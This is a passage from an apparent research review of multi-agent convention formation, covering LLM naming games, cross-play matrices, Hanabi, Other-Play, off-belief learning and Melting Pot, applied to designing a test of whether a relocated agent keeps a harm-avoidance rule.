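The lead wasn't entirely due to chance, though. These agents chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn and 48.7% on their second, neither detectably different from an even split, but 56.3% of the time on their third. The imbalance came from how they responded to mixed histories. Agents that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. Agents that had played Q against M, and then M against Q, chose Q next only 45.1% of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it emerges as agents interact, even though they show no preference when tested alone.

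Collective bias makes it harder to produce two groups with opposite conventions, and the problem gets worse as groups grow. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible five-interaction history, which let them simulate large populations with less computation. Chance early choices usually decided the outcome in small groups, but in large ones they averaged out and the favoured word won. When groups based on GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending in "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as group size increased. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Researchers should therefore keep groups small and test several pairs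 of options first, because extra runs don't help if they all end in the same convention.

Changing which agents can meet seldom changes which word wins. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed between 1,000 and 100,000 of these simulated agents on networks of different shapes. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. In one exception, groups of 100,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" always settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other, and always on "he" when each agent had four fixed neighbours.

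A more dependable method is to add agents that never change their convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues took groups that had already agreed on a name and added a committed minority that always used the other one. The minority converted everyone else once it exceeded a critical share of the population, which ranged from 2% for Llama 3 agents giving up the name they favoured less to 67% for Llama 2 agents. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents, so researchers could not rely on that convention to last until the move. The critical share also depends on where the committed agents are in the network. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, Passaro and colleagues found a median critical share of 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest connections.

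These results also expose a danger in the transfer test, since a newcomer that sticks to its home convention is a committed minority of one. The Llama 3 groups in the minority experiment had 48 members, so 2% of the group was a single agent. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping and Convergence* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) studied a simpler model, where agents copy whatever most of their neighbours have been doing. In many settings, a committed minority that moved around eventually converted the whole population. If residents of the orchard switched sides to suit a newcomer, the collisions would stop and the newcomer would seem to have adapted. Freezing the residents' weights would not prevent this, because the language models' weights stayed fixed in these experiments and only their recent history changed.

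That history creates a second difficulty, because an agent that remembers only five interactions has no record of its home population after its fifth meeting with the hosts. It would adopt their convention quickly, but only because it had forgotten its own. It would lose a harm rule just as quickly if the rule were stored only in that memory.

Longer memories can also keep a population from settling on one convention. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 naming games with groups of 16 agents on eight networks, giving every agent three neighbours and a memory of 2, 5 or 10 interactions. The more the agents remembered, the more names survived to the end. In clustered networks, each cluster agreed on a name separately, so between 89% and 94% of late interactions succeeded even though the group as a whole still used several names. A high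 success rate is therefore poor evidence that a population has one convention, and researchers would also need to pair members that don't normally meet. Agents that linked two clusters coordinated less well than others in the same network. They would also be unrepresentative newcomers to another population, since they had already dealt with more than one convention in their own.

### Whether the models already knew the game

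Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the naming-game groups developed conventions of their own. They argue that the simulation makes agreement almost automatic, because its code deletes an agent's other names after a match. Their main objection is that language models were probably trained on text about coordination games and may be reproducing the expected result. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what to do after a success and how it would end. Most models' answers identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that the players would converge.

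In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models took "globally" to mean between two players. When asked, every model they tested answered that it was facing one opponent, not a population. Repeating the first successful name forever works well for two players, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different names. The payoffs also favour no particular letter, so an agent that knows the game still can't tell which one will win. And a model that was only reproducing a remembered outcome should not abandon an established name under pressure from a minority, or spontaneously, as Llama 3.1 did.

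The reply is convincing about which name wins and about the reversals, but less so about the claim that agreement doesn't depend on prior knowledge. Much of the convergence comes from repeating what worked, and a model could have learned that strategy from its training data. This matters less for a transfer test, which can use two groups with different names however they came to agree. Prior knowledge is a greater problem for the harm rule. A language model's training data includes a great deal about not injuring people, so a model that still avoids harm after a move may be following a rule it didn't learn from its home population. Reinforcement learners that start from random weights don't have this problem.

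### Comparing groups with a cross-play matrix

Researchers can look for different conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs and recording how well each pair does. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, define a convention as a set of policies that work well together, so that knowing which sets two agents belong to is enough to predict whether they will coordinate. They identify these sets from a cross-play matrix:

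*X*ᵢⱼ = *J*(πᵢ, πⱼ)

Here πᵢ and πⱼ are the policies of agents *i* and *j*, and *J* is the expected total reward the two earn together in one episode. The diagonal entries come from self-play, in which an agent is paired with a copy of itself.

Researchers could train four groups of foragers with different seeds. They could then take one agent from each group and have every pair meet 20 times on a path, scoring 1 point for each successful pass.

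| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 19 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent 2** | 18 | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| **Agent 3** | 2 | 1 | 19 | 18 |
| **Agent 4** | 1 | 2 | 18 | 19 |

Agents 1 and 2 have never met but do almost as well together as each does with its own copy, and so do agents 3 and 4. The two blocks of high scores suggest two conventions, each followed by two groups. The mean score of 7 across the six pairings of different agents would hide this, because four agents that are all mediocre partners for one another could have the same mean.

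With dozens of agents in no particular order, the blocks are hard to see. Sriraman and colleagues find them in two ways. They cluster agents whose rows look alike, or they approximate the matrix as a product:

*X* ≈ *ZWZ*ᵀ

Each row of *Z* gives one agent's degree of membership in each convention, from 0 to 1, and the diagonal matrix *W* holds the reward agents get from sharing each convention. For the foragers, *Z* would assign agents 1 and 2 wholly to one convention and agents 3 and 4 wholly to the other, and both diagonal entries in *W* would be about 18.5. The product is then 18.5 inside the blocks and 0 outside them, and every entry is within 2 points of the true score. With either method, researchers must choose the number of conventions in advance.

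The entries in *W* show whether the two conventions work about equally well, as the test requires. An agent could also belong to both sets and so score well with everyone. *ConventionPlay*'s main purpose is to train such agents, which first find out whether a partner can manage something better. In a matching game with unequal rewards, these agents tried other actions for three to six steps before joining a partner committed to the worst convention, while most agents trained by other methods joined it within three. Across the games with unequal rewards, they lost at most about 5% with inflexible partners and gained 10 to 50% with adaptable ones. A newcomer that is slow to adopt a local rule may be doing the same thing, so researchers should observe it long enough to tell whether it is experimenting or inflexible.

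Using seeds to stand in for separately built agents seems reasonable, though the evidence is limited. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, varied details of the training code as well as the seed and found no meaningful further loss in cross-play. They tested one game, Yokai, and one method, Other-Play, which is designed to keep arbitrary conventions from forming. Agents trained in the ordinary way might be more sensitive to changes in the training code.

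A low entry in the matrix, like a falling score in Hanabi, does not show which rule two agents disagree about. Agents 1 and 3 might pass on different sides, or pass on the same side but disagree about who gives way at a junction. If the score included injuries, one of them might be taking the shortcut and hurting the other. The matrix can also miss a difference. One group might avoid blue berries and another red ones. If both kinds are harmless and nobody punishes anyone for eating them, mixed pairs score no lower than pairs from the same group. Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge that relying on rewards is a limitation and suggest adding records of what the agents did.

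### Locating a convention in Hanabi

Hanabi allows a more precise measurement, because the rules make it possible to calculate how risky each move is. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and try to lay down each colour in numerical order. They can spend a turn telling the partner which of its cards have a certain colour or number. Playing a card that doesn't fit costs the team a life. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, introduced a measure that compares the risk a player appears to take with what happens:

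Δ = mean *P*(life lost) − actual rate of lives lost

For each card played, *P* is the probability of failure given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. If players fail much less often than this predicts, their hints probably carry some agreed extra meaning. For example, a hint that a card is red leaves its number unknown, so playing it at once seems risky. The most advanced agents in the study made such plays at an average calculated risk of 41.1% but failed only 0.8% of the time.

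Those agents came from off-belief learning, a method in which the first level learns to take past actions only at face value and later levels can read progressively more into them. The overall gap rose from 1.57 points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5. Fukushima and Puphal then applied the measure to 425 games that people had played online and found a gap of 26.16 points. The people had a larger gap than level 5 but scored lower, averaging 18.52 points a game against 24.16, so the gap does not simply reflect skill. A gap also does not prove that a convention exists, because a partner that happens to give hints about playable cards will produce one too.

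Unlike a cross-play score, this measure can be calculated separately for each situation. Much of the difference between people and agents came from hints about one card that prompted the partner to play another. After colour hints of this kind, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5. In the clearest cases, people played a card they had been told nothing about. The calculated chance of failure was 69.6%, but they failed 5.7% of the time. This fits the finesse, a technique that the players' online community teaches.

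To measure how much individual conventions contributed to the score, Fukushima and Puphal stopped level 5 agents from using them. When they prevented both players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. But the agents often played the same cards a turn later, so they were still using the convention after a delay. When the researchers banned the agents from ever playing a card known only by colour, the score fell by 5.77 points and the gap shrank to 3.5.

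They also blocked the eight types of play that contributed most to the gap, first separately and then together. The separate losses added up to 0.77 points, but the joint loss was 1.84. The largest single loss, 0.39 points, was mostly due to the disruption, because blocking equally frequent plays at random caused a loss of 0.27. These agents could evidently replace a blocked signal with another that was still available. A moved forager might similarly give up its left-hand habit on narrow paths but keep it at junctions, so researchers shouldn't judge adoption by a single kind of meeting.

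A similar gap could be measured in the orchard. Two agents that picked sides independently and at random would collide in half their meetings, so a group that collides in 3% of its meetings has a gap of 47 percentage points. But a left-passing group and a right-passing group would have the same gap, so it would measure how much each group relies on a convention without identifying which one.

### What the two populations need to share

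The main evidence that the conventions differ should be the record of which side each agent takes, with low scores between agents from the two groups as supporting evidence. The researchers should also raise at least two groups with each convention. An agent that moves from one left-passing group to another meets new partners under the same rule, so its behaviour there shows how much of any change comes from unfamiliar partners alone.

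To match the groups in skill, researchers would compare how well each group does among its own members and how many berries its agents collect alone. If the right-passers are also faster pickers, a newcomer might lose berries to them for reasons unrelated to the passing convention. Twenty groups split evenly between the two conventions would give 100 possible pairs of a left-passing and a right-passing group, so researchers could reject poor matches. They would have to choose the pairs before moving any agents, since choosing afterwards would let them favour the result they expected.

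The harm rule is the hardest part to match, and the experiments on conventions offer little help because none was designed to teach a harm rule. The berry-planting game does let players hurt each other, with a beam that removes a player for 200 steps. Agents with competing tastes used the beam more than agents that all wanted the same colour, and agents that started in a field of one colour learned not to use it. They may have had no rule against using it, but also no reason to fight. Similarly, two groups of foragers could have equally few injuries, one because it avoids the shortcut and the other because it has plenty of berries elsewhere. Before the move, researchers would have to put agents from both groups at the entrance to the shortcut, with good bushes beyond it and someone picking below, and count how often they stay off it.

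## Other-Play and training without arbitrary conventions

The transfer test needs groups that have settled on different arbitrary conventions. Many researchers want to prevent such conventions, because agents that rely on them work badly with strangers. Their best-known method, Other-Play, discourages any convention whose mirror image would have earned the same reward, such as passing on the left. Avoiding injuries has no such mirror image, so researchers could in principle use the method to separate arbitrary conventions from rules like this one before they move any agents.

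### Coordinating at a first meeting

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe the problem of zero-shot coordination in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Independent designers each train an agent for a cooperative game, in which all players receive the same reward. The agents then play together for the first time, with no time to retrain. The designers may agree on a training method in advance, but they cannot share the resulting policies or a common set of names for the game's states and actions.

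A lever game shows why agents trained in self-play can fail to coordinate with agents from other training runs. Two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. An agent trained in self-play settles on one of the nine 1-point levers and earns 1 point with its training partner. An agent from another run may have settled on any of the nine, so the two match one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average. If both choose the tenth lever, they earn 0.9 every time, and they can find it without shared labels for the levers because it is the only one with a different reward.

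This solution works only if the stranger is looking for it too. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that an agent trained to do well with many self-play agents would choose at random among the nine better levers, because none of those agents uses the tenth. The residents in the transfer test resemble those self-play agents, since they have a convention and never trained to meet strangers. If the residents had all settled on the fourth lever, a newcomer that always pulled the tenth would earn nothing.

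### How Other-Play works

Other-Play starts from a list of the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged:

*P*(φ(*s*′) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

*R*(φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = *R*(*s*, *a*)

The first line means that a relabelled action leads to the relabelled consequence with the same probability as the original, and the second means that it earns the same reward. A similar condition applies to observations. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine levers with equal rewards is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the tenth is not, because the reward changes.

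Self-play looks for the two policies with the highest expected reward *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the policies that do best on average when a random symmetry has relabelled the partner's policy:

π* = arg max 𝔼[*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))], with φ drawn uniformly from the set of symmetries Φ

Two agents that always pull the fourth lever score 1 in self-play. Under the Other-Play objective, the partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine equal levers, so the same policy scores only 1/9. Always pulling the tenth lever scores 0.9, because no symmetry of the game swaps it with another lever. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Other-Play agents learned to pull the tenth lever, both with their training partners and with agents from other runs.

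Other-Play makes only one small change to self-play training. At the start of each episode, the program randomly picks a symmetry of the game for each agent. It uses that symmetry to relabel everything the agent observes and to translate the agent's chosen action back before carrying it out. Two agents in the same game can therefore see differently labelled versions of it. Because the rest of the training stays the same, researchers can add Other-Play to almost any self-play method.

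Suppose that every path in the orchard has two identical lanes, so swapping them is a symmetry. Two agents that each keep left under their own labelling will pass safely if they have drawn the same labelling and collide if they haven't. Keeping left then earns 0.5 points per meeting on average instead of 1, and so does keeping right. If agents could also edge past slowly, earning 0.8 points safely with any partner, Other-Play would favour edging past. The agents would earn less than two experienced left-passers, but they would still earn 0.8 points with a stranger who had trained in the same way.

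### Results in Hanabi

The first demanding test of Other-Play was Hanabi, a card game with a maximum score of 25. Swapping the colours of the cards leaves the game unchanged, so Hu and colleagues used colour swaps as the symmetries. They added Other-Play to the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi at the time, with and without an extra training task in which agents predicted whether each card was playable. They trained 12 agents for each version, using four network designs with three seeds each.

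| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely reduced performance with familiar partners and greatly improved it with strangers. One self-play agent gave a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its unfamiliar partner took it to mean "play your second card". The extra task also helped a great deal by itself, probably because it encouraged agents to act on the literal content of the hints.

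The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The Other-Play agent did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons on the same deck, tied in two and lost in three. The sample was small, but the result suggests that Other-Play helps agents coordinate with people as well as with agents trained the same way.

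These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports a new record for pairing Hanabi agents trained from different seeds, using a simpler method that increases a standard bonus for keeping choices random during training. The paper proves that in a simplified setting a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which treats symmetric options alike. In experiments on three games, the size of the bonus greatly affected how well separately trained agents worked together. A large bonus is therefore a risk for researchers who want groups with different conventions, because it could prevent conventions from forming.

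### Off-belief learning

Relabelling colours cannot remove every arbitrary convention in Hanabi. One of the Other-Play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That meaning stays the same however the colours are relabelled, so training with relabelled partners does not discourage the convention.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by changing what agents infer from one another's actions. An agent learns the best action, assuming that a fixed policy π₀ produced all past actions and that the policy it is learning, π₁, will produce all future ones. If π₀ acts at random, the agent can infer nothing from past actions beyond their direct effects. A hint that a card is red then means only that the card is red. Researchers can repeat the process with π₁ in place of π₀, so that agents at the next level draw inferences from how agents at the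 first level behave.

A small game from the same paper, called Cat and Dog, makes the difference easy to calculate. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points, or end the game, which earns 1 point. Bob then either guesses the animal or stops, which earns 0.5 points. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The two players share every reward.

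Two agents that train together can agree that "on" means cat and earn 10 points every time, but if one of them is paired with an agent that learned that "on" means dog, the new pair loses 10. At the first level of off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as uninformative. Guessing would earn him nothing on average, so he ends the game for 0.5. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game herself, and 5 from removing the wall, which loses 5 points but lets Bob earn 10, so she removes the wall. In the experiments, first-level agents earned 5 points with any partner, while self-play agents won 10 in about half of their pairings with agents they had not trained with and lost 10 in the rest.

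In two-player Hanabi, first-level agents scored 20.92 with their training partners and 20.85 with agents from other runs. Fourth-level agents scored 24.10 and 23.76, while Other-Play agents with the same kind of network scored 24.14 and 21.77. A direct measurement also suggests that the first level works as intended. When Fukushima and Puphal paired separately trained first-level agents, cards failed only 1.22 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted.

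However, off-belief learning would not determine which side foragers pass on. It is guaranteed to reach the same policy in every run only in games where players take turns. When two agents choose simultaneously, neither has a past action to interpret, and the method reduces to self-play. Designers could make one agent choose first and hide its choice from the other, but the order might then affect which policy the agents learned.

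### Where symmetry runs out

Treutlein and colleagues found that Other-Play can itself produce incompatible agents. In their two-stage lever game, each player pulls one of two levers, sees which lever the other player pulled, and pulls again. A match earns 1 point and a mismatch loses 1. The players can only guess in the first round, so they match half the time. After a match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching levers.

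Both plans average 0.5 points per game. The first round averages zero, and the second earns 1 point in the half of games where the first round succeeded and averages zero in the others. Other-Play therefore doesn't favor either plan, and separate runs produced different ones. When an agent that repeats is paired with one that switches, they fail in the second round whenever they succeeded in the first, so they average −0.5.

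Treutlein and colleagues fixed this with a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains up to 32 policies, scores them all with the same randomly generated function and keeps the highest-scoring one. Policies chosen this way did close to the best possible with strangers, but the rule relies on designers sharing an arbitrary choice, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the problem needed a stricter definition, under which designers share general ideas but no seeds, settings or code.

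The two-stage game also matters for moved agents because it shows that the way an agent picks up a convention can itself be a convention. After two foragers pass each other safely, they might both expect to use the same sides next time, or both expect to alternate. A newcomer that expects alternation could try to adapt and still collide with residents that keep to the same sides.

In other games, the options remain equal throughout. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked two agents to choose the same card from five. Other-Play can stop them from always choosing green, but it does not determine which card they should choose instead. Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see where its partner was attending and trained it to focus on the same objects. This improved coordination between separately trained agents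 in the card game and in two more complex environments. Similarly, a newcomer to the orchard may need to see which way a resident is leaning, as well as have no habits of its own.

Treutlein and colleagues' stricter definition rules out shared code, but researchers nearly always test these methods by running one program with several seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* found this shortcut reasonable in its Yokai experiments. The researchers trained 22 versions of Other-Play with eight seeds each. The versions differed in details such as the network type, the learning-rate schedule and the initial weights. The researchers discarded 11 versions whose agents did poorly even with their training partners. Among the other 11, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one.

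One team wrote all 22 versions, though, so they probably differed less than programs by separate teams would. Weak agents can also distort the comparison. In one version, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents, and the usual average over all pairs would have counted each of these agents many times. A few weak foragers in the orchard could likewise make a whole group look incompatible with its neighbours.

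### Language models and "natural" conventions

Language models can reach a convention without training together by reasoning from a written description of the game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave models such descriptions and told them their partners would be independently developed. In one set of experiments, each model wrote a program specifying how both players, Alice and Bob, should play Cat and Dog. The researchers then paired Alice from one program with Bob from another.

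| Model | Both roles from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Removing the wall would have earned 5 points in every column. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were the most consistent with themselves and did worst with other models, much like two populations that have each settled on a firm convention. The figures for two programs by the same model are rough because each comes from only three pairings.

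The models' written reasoning shows how the failures arose. In one game where the models chose each move directly, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged that any code was arbitrary, then reasoned that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that the "natural convention" was for "on" to mean dog. Many of the programs put each pair of options in order and matched first with first, but they disagreed about the order. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", which pairs "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order would not be a reliable guide either, because it can change with the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

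Hayler and colleagues tested this sensitivity by renaming the signals to "red light" and "blue light" and by translating the whole description into German. The payoffs stayed the same, so an agent that reasoned only from them would have behaved as before, but several models changed their behaviour. GPT models removed the wall more often when the signals were colours, while the smaller Qwen3-14B removed it less often. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time when given more reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time.

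A short shared instruction largely solved the one-round game. It told models to avoid any signal that an equivalent signal could replace, and any assignment of roles that could be reversed. With this instruction, programs written by different models averaged 4.46 points. When four models chose their moves directly, every pairing earned exactly 5 points.

The same instruction lowered scores in a ten-round version, where players had time to develop a code together. Without it, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.80 points and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.71. With it, both pairs earned exactly 50 because they revealed the answer in every round instead of developing a code. Hayler and colleagues expect off-belief learning to have the same weakness, since its first level ignores any meaning that past signals have acquired. This is a serious drawback for the transfer test, because training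 an agent not to rely on arbitrary conventions could also make it less likely to adopt those of a host population.

### What symmetry implies about harm

None of these papers applies Other-Play to harm avoidance. The argument for doing so is an inference from the method's definition, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

Suppose all foragers share one reward, equal to everyone's berries minus points for injuries. Taking the shortcut gains 3 points from extra berries and loses 10 to injuries, for a total of −7. Taking the long way scores 0. A relabelling that swapped the two routes would turn −7 into 0, so it isn't a symmetry and Other-Play never applies it. Both agents therefore always agree about which route is which, and staying off the shortcut is worth as much under Other-Play as in self-play, while the value of keeping left falls from 1 point to 0.5.

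Researchers could sort an orchard's rules by training some groups in self-play and others with Other-Play, then comparing what the groups do. A rule that appears only in the self-play groups was probably an arbitrary choice between symmetric options. Agents trained with Other-Play should still avoid collisions, perhaps by slowing down when they meet, even though they have no fixed side for passing. Reichlin's account of the driver at Dover separates a local rule from a general one in a similar way.

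This reasoning is sound where harm lowers a shared reward, but there it follows almost directly from the setup, because the designers have already included a penalty for injuries in the reward. Other-Play keeps that penalty, but it cannot add a reason to avoid harm if the reward lacks one. If the shortcut brought in berries worth 12 points instead of 3, the total would be positive and Other-Play agents would learn to take it.

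Other-Play also preserves any rule that the rewards favour, including the choice of the tenth lever, and not only rules that prevent harm. It can even preserve a silly rule if the environment enforces it. In Köster and colleagues' foraging game, the program marked any agent that ate the forbidden berry and rewarded others for punishing that agent. Swapping the forbidden berry with a permitted one would change which agents were marked, so the swap is not a symmetry and relabelling would not remove the taboo. Relabelling would remove a taboo that the agents had invented themselves in a game that treated all berries alike. Researchers who want to use Other-Play to identify silly rules would therefore have to let those rules arise from the agents' behaviour.

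Some arbitrary conventions involve no symmetry. One group of foragers might let the agent carrying more berries go first, and another the agent carrying fewer. Both rules could work equally well, but no relabelling turns "more" into "fewer" while leaving the rest of the game unchanged. Small irregularities in the map can also break a symmetry. If one bush were reachable only from the left lane, swapping the lanes would no longer be an exact symmetry. A rule can therefore survive Other-Play without being general or having anything to do with preventing harm.

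Conversely, Other-Play can eliminate a rule that prevents injuries. Suppose there are two identical banks of stones, and by convention travellers cross the northern one while pickers work below the southern one. The convention protects the pickers, but the opposite arrangement would protect them equally well, so Other-Play would discourage it. The agents would need a precaution that works under both arrangements, such as looking down before crossing or avoiding both banks. Either would be a better candidate for a general harm rule than the convention, because it wouldn't depend on where the residents worked.

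The argument is much weaker when agents have separate rewards. Swapping the shortcut with the long way still changes the game, because the traveller's gain and the picker's loss both move to the other route. But a traveller that counts only its own reward has no reason to stay off the shortcut unless somebody punishes it, and Other-Play doesn't change that.

The theory behind these methods offers the least support when one agent can gain by hurting another, and that possibility is the main reason the orchard is interesting. Hu and colleagues' proof that Other-Play is the best method for designers to share depends on a common reward, and Treutlein and colleagues showed that even with a common reward it fails when several policies tie. They also note that when interests conflict, players may disagree about which equilibrium they want. *Off-Belief Learning* leaves such games to future work.

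Researchers could still use the symmetries to build a host population. It is hard to train two groups that differ only in their conventions, but a symmetry can produce the second group from the first. Researchers could take the left-passing group and add a translation step between each agent and the orchard to swap the two lanes in everything the agent sees and does. The translated agents would pass on the right. If the lanes were identical, the agents would also collect as many berries and take the shortcut as often as before, because relabelling every player in the same way leaves all outcomes unchanged. An untranslated agent would then be the newcomer.

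That newcomer should be trained by self-play, because an agent trained with Other-Play has already met partners with swapped labels and has no preferred passing side to give up. Language models would need a further check, because rewording a situation can change their behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. If a model avoided the shortcut only until researchers renamed it "route B" and described the same injuries in different words, its restraint would have depended on the wording.

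Translated hosts would differ from the newcomer only in the translation. They would share all its other habits, including any arbitrary rule that isn't based on a symmetry, such as who goes first at a junction. A newcomer that coped well with them might still fail among agents that had learned everything separately.

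## Placing an agent among unfamiliar residents in Melting Pot

Translated hosts share most of the newcomer's habits, whereas Melting Pot provides residents that learned separately. Leibo and colleagues released it in 2021 with 21 games and about 85 tests, and Agapiou and colleagues expanded it in 2022 to more than 50 games and 250 tests. Many of the tests place one or a few agents in an established group, as the orchard test requires. But Melting Pot scores agents by their reward, and a newcomer's reward can rise either because it has learned the local rules or because it is taking advantage of its hosts.

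### Scenarios, residents and visitors

In Melting Pot, the substrate is the physical part of a game, including the map, the objects on it and the rules for how they move. Researchers can train a population on the substrate for as long as they like. To test it, they fill some of the player slots with agents from a background population that the trained agents have never met. The substrate and the background population together make a scenario. Agents never train in scenarios, just as an image classifier never trains on its test images.

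The score is the average reward of the agents under test:

score = (1/*m*) Σ 𝔼[*Rᵢ*], summed over the *m* tested agents

Here *Rᵢ* is the total reward that agent *i* collects in an episode. The background agents' rewards do not count.

In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar background agents, while in visitor mode the background agents are the majority. Visitor mode therefore corresponds to the transfer test, with a frozen agent as the newcomer and the background population as the hosts. The designers often use it to test whether newcomers pick up local conventions. The 2021 version also has universalization scenarios, in which copies of a single tested policy fill every place to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

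The designers build most background agents to behave in a particular way. They might reward an agent only for collecting one colour of object, or write a short script that switches between trained behaviours. In Clean Up, where apples stop growing if nobody cleans the river, one scripted agent cleans only when others do. Researchers can therefore choose the background agents' convention, but they do not choose or record the convention a newcomer learned in its original population, so the newcomer may already follow the local rule when it arrives.

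### Visits where following the residents pays

Pure Coordination in the Matrix is the closest of these games to passing on a path. Eight players collect objects in three colours, and when two players meet, they earn more the more closely their collections match. No colour is worth more than another. If a resident holds only colour A, a newcomer with three A objects and one B earns 0.75 points from the meeting.

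Leibo and colleagues trained one group with each of three learning algorithms, then placed single agents among seven residents that all collected the same colour. The table shows average scores. The fourth row gives a rough upper limit, the scores of agents that trained in the test scenario itself.

| | Home group | Residents collect A | Residents collect B | Residents collect C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
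| A3C | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| OPRE | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| V-MPO | 4.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Trained in the scenario | – | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Random actions | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

An agent that always collected the same colour could do well with one set of residents but would earn almost nothing with the other two. Its average would be about a third of the upper limit, or 1.1 points. By this rough standard, the A3C agents (1.8 on average) and the V-MPO agents (1.4) adapted somewhat, and the OPRE agents (1.0) may not have adapted at all. The A3C agents' higher score with the first residents might mean that they had collected colour A in their home population and only partly stopped doing so. Confirming this would require a record of what they were carrying at each meeting.

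Allelopathic Harvest is a smaller version of the berry-planting game in Köster and colleagues' work on conventions, with 16 players, 348 plants and three colours. In one scenario, four visitors whose favourite berry is red join twelve residents that persistently plant green. At each step, an unripe plant ripens with probability

*p* = 5 × 10⁻⁶ × (number of plants of its colour)

A field of 348 unripe green plants therefore produces about 0.61 berries per step. If the visitors kept a quarter of the field red, it would produce only 0.38. Even with red berries counted double, the crop would be worth 0.42 points per step to them, so they do better by giving up red.

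Visitors trained on their own reward averaged between 125.5 and 140.3 points here, compared with 161.2 for an agent trained in the scenario and between 33.1 and 63.8 for the same visitors in their home groups. The visitors may have adopted the local convention, but they would also have scored well if they had planted nothing and eaten what the residents grew. The return does not show which they did.

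Agapiou and colleagues later paired this scenario with one in which the twelve residents plant red. The four visitors prefer red in both. The second scenario comes close to the control that the orchard test needs, in which an agent moves to strangers who share its convention. However, the visitors' preference for red could still explain any red planting in the first scenario.

A visitor's score can also depend almost entirely on the residents. In one version of Collaborative Cooking, none of the 2021 agents learned to cook, and they scored zero in their home groups. They scored between 125 and 212 when each was the only visitor among three competent residents. An agent that acted at random scored 199. In the 2022 tests, the random agent beat every trained agent in the equivalent scenarios because it stayed out of the residents' way while the others interfered.

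### Visits where harming the residents pays

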